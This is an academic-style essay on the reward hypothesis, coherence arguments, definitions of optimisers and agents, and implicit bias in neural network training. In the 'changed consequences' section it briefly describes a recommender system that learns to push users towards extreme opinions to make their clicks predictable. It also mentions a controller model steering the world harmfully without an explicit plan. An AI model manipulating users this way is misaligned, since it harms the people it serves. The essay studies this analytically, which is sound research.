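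Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered richer goals in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through reward alone. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The reward function must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. They proved that for each kind of task, there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

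A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and pressing either button takes it to the other room. The task is to press the same button in both rooms, so "always left" and "always right" are acceptable, but the two policies that press left in one room and right in the other are not.

Suppose some Markov reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal. Both policies then achieve the highest possible value in each room. In either room, the agent can therefore press either button and still get that value if it continues optimally. This makes the mixed policies optimal too, so no Markov reward function makes only the acceptable policies optimal.

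Even a weaker requirement, that each acceptable policy score higher than each mixed one, cannot be met. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards from the buttons it presses in the two rooms. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards from the left and right buttons in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. The acceptable policies have a combined value of (L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂), and the mixed policies have a combined value of (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂). These totals are equal, so at least one mixed policy must score at least as high as one of the acceptable ones.

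Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent should act differently in the two states. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and otherwise reports failure. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the tasks had no Markov reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Such tasks are therefore not just artificial corner cases, at least in small environments. But the theorem does not show that they exist in every environment. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) states it informally for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two buttons, a reward function can make either button optimal, or both.

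Memory removes the difficulty in the two rooms. If the state includes the last button the agent pressed, the designer can give a reward of 1 for pressing the same one again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general tool for this, the reward machine, which keeps just enough of the past to make the reward Markov again. In its example, an agent collects ore and takes it to a marketplace, where it earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The machine keeps track of what the agent is carrying, since the agent's location does not show this. Similarly, a chess program has to include in the state whether the king has already moved, because this affects whether it may castle and the arrangement of the pieces does not show it.

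What a function over states can express depends on what the designer includes in a state and on how many environments the function has to cover. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A designer who fixes the reward in advance may therefore need to know which environment the agent will act in.

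### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Another way to test the hypothesis is to start from preferences and ask when numbers can represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this for lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
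- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B keeps this preference when the same chance of some third lottery C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. We can give an apple a utility of 1 and chocolate a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an apple (with chocolate otherwise), a banana has a utility of 0.6. A coin flip between an apple and chocolate has an expected utility of 0.5, so the person prefers the banana.

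The numbers have no meaning beyond the preferences they represent. Multiplying them all by 10 and adding 3 gives a utility function that represents the same person's preferences equally well. Abel and Ho compare this to the relation between grammar and meaning. A reward of 7 is like a word in an unknown language, and gets its meaning only from the preferences it helps to express.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the theorem to histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent might go through. The four axioms guarantee a utility for each history. The reward for a step can then be defined as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*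 (2026) splits a reward for a whole sequence into steps in the same way, using states that record the sequence so far. The drawback is that the agent, or whoever rewards it, may have to remember everything that has happened.

A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It makes the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues as h equal to

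u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. Putting the same first step in front of two histories may thus weaken the preference between them, but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward function with such discounts represents them.

The task with the two rooms violates the fifth axiom. The agent should prefer left in the second room if it pressed left in the first, and right if it pressed right. Changing the first step therefore reverses this preference, which cannot happen under any discount.

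Some ordinary goals violate the other axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose expected energy use is at most 6 units per trip. Plan A takes 30 minutes and uses 5 units, while plan B takes 20 minutes and uses 8. The company prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin to choose between A and a third plan, C, or between B and C, where C takes 40 minutes and uses 2 units. The mixture of A and C averages 35 minutes and 3.5 units, and the mixture of B and C averages 30 minutes and 5 units. Both respect the limit, so the company now prefers the faster mixture, the one with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

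Attitudes to risk cause similar problems. In one example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action that earns 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy without memory cannot do this. They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding information to the state. If the state includes the first reward, a Markov reward function can make the cautious policy optimal. But a preference for low variance also conflicts with the independence axiom in general, and more memory does not fix that. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines risk-sensitive tasks, tasks with several objectives, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

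Completeness is open to doubt too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis rules out goals that are incomparable, as some philosophers think justice and mercy are. Being unable to rank two outcomes is different from finding them equally good, and a single number cannot represent the difference.

Bowling and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. It holds for goals that satisfy their axioms, and a defender can reply that rational goals would satisfy them. That reply is fairly convincing for circular preferences but much less so for the taxi company's energy limit, which is a sensible thing to want.

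### Whether every behaviour maximises something

Functions over whole histories have the opposite defect, because for any behaviour there is some function of this kind that fits it. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, makes this objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, we can define a utility function U that is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, the highest possible value, so it maximises U. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function that counts its twitches, but it has no goal in any ordinary sense.

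Shah was responding to the argument that a highly capable AI will avoid inconsistent choices, because they waste resources, and will therefore behave like an expected utility maximiser. A standard example of inconsistency is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) observes that these choices are inconsistent only if the traveller cares about being in particular cities. If the traveller's utility function is defined over histories, it may assign value to round trips, which would make the same choices consistent.

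One reply is to require that a utility function depend only on states. The traveller then counts as inconsistent, provided that staying at home was an option. But this restriction excludes some reasonable aims. The same essay gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot of the world in any single year might not contain enough information to show whether she has succeeded. Another example is a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

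The restriction is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which differences between states count. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburnt, and has new memories, so strictly speaking she has not returned to the same state. The essay concludes that formal coherence is a poor guide to how a real system will behave. A later note on the essay questions its two definitions of coherence but not its general argument. Even a function over states can be trivial if it isn't required to distinguish between them, since a reward of 0 in every state makes every policy optimal.

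A different reply appeals to simplicity. If the corridor had a thousand cells, "reward 1 at the right-hand end" would still be a short description, and it would predict what a competent agent will do if someone moves it to another cell or opens a shortcut. The function U only lists what the policy does in each case, so it is no simpler than the behaviour and does not explain it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but shifts the question to when it is a good idea to model a system as a utility maximiser. On that view, the twitching robot is not a counterexample, because modelling it as a utility maximiser adds nothing to the observation that it twitches. Anyone who uses this test still has to decide how simple the description must be and what language to write it in.

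Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes an agent that already has preferences and shows how to summarise them, so it does not settle which of these views is right. With three outcomes, for example, three numbers replace a separate judgement about each pair of infinitely many lotteries. The theorem does not show that a given system has preferences, that these concern states rather than histories, that the utility function is simple, or that the system calculates utilities when it chooses. If every action has a known result, most of the axioms have no effect and the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking.

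Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still give some reason to expect advanced AI to become goal-directed. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Pressure towards such behaviour is plausible where developers train systems on the results of long tasks, because a system that travels in circles gets a low score. But this pressure would come from how developers train the system, and the axioms do not imply it.

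## What makes a system an optimiser

The theorems about preferences assume an agent and don't specify which physical systems are agents, or optimisers of any kind. Some competing definitions are based on the results a system brings about, and others on the calculations inside it or on what it would do if its circumstances changed. Even whether a thermostat counts as an optimiser depends on the definition.

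### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation as steering the future towards preferred outcomes comes with a measure, which he set out in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It compares the number of possible states with the number that rank at least as high as the actual outcome:

power in bits = log₂(all possible states / states at least as good as the outcome)

If there are 1,024 possible states and the outcome is the eighth best, the optimisation power is log₂(1,024/8) = log₂(128) = 7 bits. The best state would give 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of states that are at least as good as the outcome.

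Counting states this way assumes that they are all equally likely when nothing is optimising. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore includes a default distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if nobody acts, or if somebody takes some standard action. If one of those eight best states would come about half the time anyway, reaching the eighth best counts as one bit of optimisation.

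The formula also ignores effort, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected. A program that draws 128 states at random and keeps the best will typically score about 7 bits, the same as a program that goes straight to an equally good one. Yudkowsky can reply that he accounts for effort elsewhere, by defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources.

A harder problem is that every system hits a small target under some preference ordering. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would get credit for 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky therefore adds two conditions. Describing a system's preferences and power must shorten the total description of what it does, and there must be no better description that leaves optimisation out. For example, we can fully describe the behaviour of a coin that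 always lands heads without attributing a preference to it.

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) tests definitions of this type on a bottle cap. Without the cap the water would probably spill or evaporate, so the cap keeps the water in a small share of the places where it could be. Filan admits that Yudkowsky's second condition excludes the cap, which is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. His other example is his own liver, which has no such simple description. If it stopped working he would earn nothing, and hardly anything it could do differently would make him much richer. But it would be odd to conclude that his liver is optimising his bank balance. One reader suggested that the liver affects his income only through his health, so health is the better candidate for its goal. Filan thinks an account of subgoals might help, but that it would have to refer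 to what a system computes.

Filan also found the opposite kind of counterexample in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a spare thermostat takes over whenever the first one fails. Removing the first would not change the temperature, so a definition based on what would happen without it would not count it as optimising, even though it controls the heating.

Filan's main objection is that Yudkowsky's conditions depend on the observer. Someone who has a program's source code can calculate each of its steps without mentioning goals, so the program is not an optimiser for that person. Yudkowsky accepts this, and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to humans either. His position is coherent, but Filan wanted a definition that developers could apply to a network's code before running it. Because developers have the code,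 the network would not count as an optimiser for them under Yudkowsky's conditions.

### Returning to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on.

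Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by using gradient descent to minimise (x² − 2)². At x = 1 the slope is −4, so a learning rate of 0.001 moves x to 1.004, and further steps bring it to about 1.414. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next step takes x to 2.916, but the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin, which is too broad. After an overwrite with −3 the program would settle at −1.414, and from 50 it would overshoot further with each step.

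A ball in a valley is an optimising system in this sense, and so is a tree, which can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Colliding billiard balls are not, because moving one changes where the others come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. The bottle cap does not qualify because the water starts in the target set, inside the bottle, and any that gets out does not return. Flint also excludes a feed-forward network that recognises faces, which computes its answer in a single pass from input to output.

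*Defining optimization*, a wiki page, notes that most attempted definitions count any movement towards such a resting place as optimisation, whereas people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. It may therefore seem wrong to put a ball in the same class as a person with a plan, but Flint replies that optimisation comes in degrees. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system with the robot survives more kinds of disturbance. That system is also easier to retarget, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, while no tiny change to the ball would send it there.

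The definition does not identify which part of the system is the optimiser. Flint thinks this question often has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, and he dismisses the puzzle about the liver on the same grounds. His view works well for trees but less well for a spam filter that its developers keep retraining. In that case the trained model can be separated from the process that corrects it, and we wanted to know which of them has the objective.

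Flint's definition also seems to miss some programs that solve optimisation problems. For example, a program can find the minimum of x² − 6x by solving the equation 2x − 6 = 0, without moving gradually towards 3. If someone overwrites an intermediate result, the program will give the wrong answer.

### Selection, control and internal search

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process can produce any candidate, find out how good it is and try another, and only its final choice matters. Demski's example is an algorithm that tries many combinations of weights for a neural network. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile receives information from its sensors as it flies, but it cannot undo a wrong turn. Thermostats are controllers too, and Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats.

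This difference makes Yudkowsky's measure easier to apply to a selection process, where the candidates and the criterion are given, so we can compare the final choice with a random one. To apply it to a missile, we first have to decide which other paths the missile could have taken, and we may also have to infer its target from its behaviour.

Demski does not claim that the boundary between selection and control is sharp. Someone who plays a row of slot machines with unknown odds can return to any machine at any time, as in selection, but pays for every attempt, as in control. He also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing the same system. A chess program is a controller during a game, because every move is final, but it selects each move by comparing many continuations. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since a program may be very good at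 finding the moves its own formula rates highest and still lose games because the formula is bad.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, because it requires a running system to search internally, comparing candidates by a criterion that it explicitly represents. One of their examples is TreeQN, a network with planning built into its architecture. It estimates the value of an action by working through a tree of possible futures in its internal representation of the environment.

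The main reason to look inside a system is to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a system will keep pursuing an objective when conditions change if it calculates its actions from that objective. Evolution gave most organisms only fixed rules of thumb, but humans can also plan, and they have used this ability to build computers, which had no precedent in evolution.

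Demski objects that defining optimisers by internal search leaves out controllers that steer powerfully without searching. A model could learn to push the world in a harmful direction with no plan that anyone could find inside it, much as a plant grows towards light. He thinks such a model could be severely misaligned, though it would not carry out an explicitly planned betrayal. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede the point. They assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

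It is also unclear what counts as a search. An image classifier scores each label and outputs the highest-scoring one, so in a thin sense it compares candidates by a number. Hubinger and colleagues, who do not generally count classifiers as optimisers, could reply that the classifier calculates its scores directly from the image, without trying out labels and evaluating them. That distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a network with billions of parameters. Filan, who favours a definition based on internal mechanism, wrote in a later review of his post that he knew of no such definition that avoids his counterexamples and can be checked without running the system.

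### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps people predict what the system does. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns his idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares, sees cheese on the left or on the right, and moves one way or the other. The hypothesis is that it wants the cheese, with a utility U of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. To test this, we need to know what the hypothesis predicts, and a mouse may want cheese without being good at finding it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the mouse could have. For each one they take the most random behaviour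 that achieves it, in order to assume nothing else about the mouse. For a single choice, these behaviours have the form

π_β(d|s) = exp(β · U(s, d)) / Σ exp(β · U(s, d′)), summed over every option d′

Here s is the situation, d is the option, and β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the better option. The measure takes the β that predicts the real behaviour best and compares the result with a random guess among the n options:

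MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d|s)] − ln(1/n)

where E is the average over what the mouse really does. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best value of β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which predicts exactly that percentage. The average logarithm is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random has 0. With several decisions, the calculation adds up the terms for all of them.

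The measure does not depend on the scale of the utility function, and it is 0 for any utility that the system's choices cannot affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also gets 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they mention that such a mouse could get a negative score instead.

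One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The agent's goal-directedness score fell as more of its moves were made random. In a second test, the agent stayed optimal but the task became easier, with the goal extended from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward function fell, because more ways of behaving would have earned a high reward. However, the score stayed high when the algorithm could find the utility function that fitted best. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour was consistent with the goal of reaching those particular squares. A high score is thus evidence of some goal, but the goal that fits best may not be the one that the system's designers rewarded.

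The score depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, which is the triviality argument again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that leave the actions out, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. But restricting the variables may leave out the one the system pursues, so they advise against treating a low score as proof that a system has no goal.

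The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may reach different parts of an environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that analysing the algorithms inside a network could avoid this problem, but they consider measures of behaviour more practical for now.

### Responding to changed consequences

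A goal can also predict a system's behaviour by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water about as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

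Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1. Trying to go left now gives the mouse a 0.7 chance, and trying to go right gives it 0.3. The mouse is an agent if it learns of this change and starts going left. If it keeps going right, it was never doing so to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that uses many such experiments to work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

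The method can reveal aims that designers did not intend. A recommender system trained to get clicks might push people towards extreme opinions, because this would make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By their definition, the system would still be trying to influence people's opinions.

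The strongest objection is that whether something counts as an agent depends on what we include in the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, they say that a trained reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes, but that the training process is. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. However, a bottle cap also counts as an agent if we include its designer, who would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle.

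A system can change its behaviour even when its parameters are fixed. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. A language model can be tested the same way if it can read about the change in its prompt and act differently without retraining.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) treats a machine as an agent if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as the beliefs of something solving a POMDP, regardless of how the machine was created. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings and has to form beliefs about it. Under this approach, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world. MacDermott and colleagues would give the same machine a score of 0, because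 nothing it does has an effect.

### Seven systems compared

Chess programs are useful for comparing the definitions because very different mechanisms can produce similar moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these numbers to choose which continuations to explore, and the program then plays a move that the search has explored often. Training adjusts the network to predict both the moves that the search selects and the results of the games. The program can also play without the search, by choosing the move to which the network assigns the highest probability.

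The lookup table in the comparison lists one good move for each chess position. It is imaginary, since chess has far too many positions for anyone to store.

| System | Small target | Returns after disturbance | Selection or control | Internal search | Goal predicts behaviour | Adapts to changed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No: "it rolls downhill" is simpler | Yes, weakly | Neither | No | Yes, if its direction counts as a choice | Unclear |
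| Bottle cap | No: "a rigid object" is simpler | No | Neither | No | No: it has only one option | No, without its designer |
| Thermostat | No: a simple rule describes it | Yes, with the room | Control | No | Yes | No, without its designer |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes, within its basin | Selection | Yes | Yes, if each step counts as a choice | Yes, if someone changes the loss |
| Lookup table for chess | Yes, for an observer without the table | Yes, with the game | Control | No | Yes | No |
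| AlphaZero's network alone | Yes | Yes, with the game | Control | Only if the network learned to search | Yes | No, unless retrained |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Yes | Yes, with the game | Control, with selection inside | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Most of these verdicts apply the definitions to cases not covered in the original sources, and some are open to argument. The ball is marked unclear in the last column because it rolls somewhere else if someone reshapes the bowl, which looks like adaptation. But it responds only to the slope beneath it, so it stays where it is even if there is a deep pit behind a small ridge. Gradient descent can get stuck in the same way, so it is hard to count one as adapting and not the other. Someone who wants to distinguish them could say that the gradient descent program calculates its slope from a loss function that someone can replace separately, whereas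 the ball has only the bowl.

The chess network without search passes Flint's test during a game because its outputs affect its later inputs. If someone removes one of its pawns mid-game against a weak opponent, it plays on from the new position and will probably still win. When it only evaluates a single position, it has no later step at which to correct anything, so it fails the test, as Flint's face-recognising network does. Whether a trained network belongs to an optimising system in this sense therefore depends partly on how people use it.

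Suppose someone fills the lookup table by recording the move that a deterministic version of AlphaZero with search would play in each position. The table and the program then play identical games, so they score the same on Yudkowsky's formula and on the measure from MacDermott and colleagues, and they recover equally well from a lost pawn. Only definitions based on selection, internal search or changed consequences can distinguish them.

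Suppose a tournament changed the rules of chess so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The table would still deliver checkmate and lose. If someone entered the new rule into AlphaZero's search, the program would look for ways to get itself checkmated, at least in positions where the search reaches the end of the game. In other positions it would still rely on the network's estimates, which are for ordinary chess, so it would adapt only partly. The network alone would play as before, because its input doesn't include the new rule.

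A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that a program can now play provably perfect draughts from the starting position, and concluded that the game takes no optimisation power, just as water needs none to run downhill. Another reader answered that producing a solution takes optimisation even if the solution is known. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Deep Blue, which its programmers had to build only once but which has to find its moves afresh in every game. With the recorded table of AlphaZero's moves, the optimisation has clearly already happened, because AlphaZero searched for each move before anyone wrote it down and whoever consults the table only reads the result.

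Someone who only wants to beat the table at chess can ignore this history and sensibly predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. The history matters to someone who wants to know what the table will do if the rules change, or whether it has an objective that could be found and edited. The claim that a narrow AI optimises an objective is therefore true of the table as a way to predict its moves, but false as a description of how it works inside. The same applies to a chess network without search, unless it has learned during training to search within its layers.

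## Whether training a neural network is optimisation of its loss

Developers set up training as a minimisation problem. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the problem in a form that covers supervised learning, reinforcement learning and most other kinds:

minimise E(θ) + λ · Ω(θ) over all parameter settings θ

Here E measures performance on the training data, for example by the average loss. Ω is a regularisation term, an optional penalty that favours simple or robust solutions, and λ sets its weight.

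Training a neural network usually reduces its loss. Image classifiers with over a million parameters routinely reach 100 per cent accuracy on their training images, and gradient descent counts as an optimiser under most definitions of the word. Training therefore optimises the loss if "optimises" means only "reliably makes smaller". But the loss explains much less about which network training produces, and how that network will behave, than people often expect when they say that training optimises a loss.

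### New data and random labels

A low loss on the training data does not guarantee a low population loss, the average loss over all the inputs the network could receive after training. Maier and colleagues give the example of a network trained to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. It may learn to associate foliage with insects, which does not raise its loss on the training photographs, and then fail when an insect appears on an unusual background.

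In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether a network with thousands of training images can reach a very low loss without finding a real pattern in them. To remove the pattern, they replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained several networks on the relabelled images, with the same settings as for the true labels. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

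| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also reached 100 per cent on the true training labels. The same network, trained by the same procedure, therefore fitted true and random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but it became a useful classifier only with the true labels and otherwise guessed at random on new images. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. A larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels on ImageNet, drawn from a thousand categories, and the networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

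If anything, this is strong evidence that training lowers the loss, because it did so even where there was nothing to learn. It also shows that a low loss cannot be why a network works on new images, since the useless networks had a low loss too.

Zhang and colleagues switched regularisers such as the penalty Ω on and off, and found that the Inception network generalised fairly well without them. When it was trained on true labels, adding randomly cropped images and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised its test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. The regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With its regularisers on, the larger network still fitted about 90 per cent of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

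The experiments also undermined a standard way of guaranteeing good performance on new data, which was to show that a type of model is too limited to fit random labels. A network that can fit any labels has no such guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that networks can generalise, but that their architecture alone doesn't explain why. An explanation must also include factors such as the structure of the data, the size of the parameters or the bias of the training algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the data can be harmless.

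Even when trained on randomly labelled images, a neural network learns something about the images themselves as well as storing the labels, and the loss does not measure this. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that when such networks were then trained on new images, the earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Implicit bias

When many parameter settings have the same loss, something other than the loss must determine which one training reaches. A training procedure's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias.

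A model with two parameters is enough to show it. The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂. The only training example has the input (1, 2) and the correct answer 5, so the loss is

(w₁ + 2 · w₂ − 5)²

Any pair of parameters with w₁ + 2 · w₂ = 5 has a loss of zero, and there are infinitely many such pairs. The slope of the loss is always twice as steep for w₂ as for w₁, so gradient descent changes w₂ by twice as much. With a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches (1, 2) in a single step from (0, 0) and (3.4, 0.8) in a single step from (3, 0).

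Both models fit the training data perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4. The loss provides no basis for choosing between these answers, and the difference comes entirely from the starting point.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its slope's usual size. In this example, that cancels the difference between the two slopes, so both parameters move by the same amount. From (0, 0), Adam settles at about (1.67, 1.67), which also has zero loss and predicts 1.67 for the new input. Someone who knew the loss, data and starting point but not the optimiser could not tell which of these predictions the trained model would make.

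Here, gradient descent ends at the zero-loss point nearest to where it started. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves this for models with a single artificial neuron, provided that the neuron's output always rises with its input, the steps are infinitesimally small and training reaches zero loss. If training starts at zero, the nearest point is also the one with the smallest parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a bias of this kind might help to explain why networks generalise, but added that it doesn't explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

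### Depth in matrix completion

Matrix completion is a more realistic problem with many equally good solutions. Suppose a film service has a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, and most of the ratings are missing. The known ratings are the training data and the missing ones are the test data. Any numbers in the empty cells give zero training loss, so the missing ratings can't be predicted unless the table has some structure. Usually the table is assumed to have low rank, which means that each row combines the same few patterns of taste in different proportions.

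Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, trained models to recover the hidden entries of random 100 by 100 tables with a rank of 5 or 10. Instead of adjusting the entries W directly, they wrote W as a product of two, three or four matrices and ran gradient descent on those. Each factor was also 100 by 100, so the number of factors affected neither which tables the product could represent nor the loss of any given table. A description of training that mentions only the loss of the finished table therefore gives no reason to expect the number of factors to matter. But when few entries were visible, models with three or four factors recovered the hidden ones much more accurately than models with two.

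If gradient descent adjusts the table directly, it changes only the cells that have a known rating, and the others keep their initial values. *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) points out that if the table is written as a product of two or more factors, gradient descent also changes the cells without a known rating.

They do so in a way that favours strong patterns. The strength of each pattern in the table is a number called a singular value, and a table with low rank has only a few that aren't zero. Arora and colleagues show that, apart from a constant and the push from the data, a singular value σ changes at a speed proportional to

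σ^(2 − 2/N)

where N is the number of factors. With one factor the exponent is 0, so strong and weak patterns respond equally. With two it is 1, and a pattern of strength 0.01 responds 100 times more slowly than one of strength 1. With three the exponent is 4/3, and the weak pattern responds about 460 times more slowly. Training starts near zero, where everything is slow. The patterns that the data support most strongly get away first and then speed up, and they may account for the known ratings before the others have moved far. The same behaviour appeared when Arora and colleagues trained on 10,000 real film ratings.

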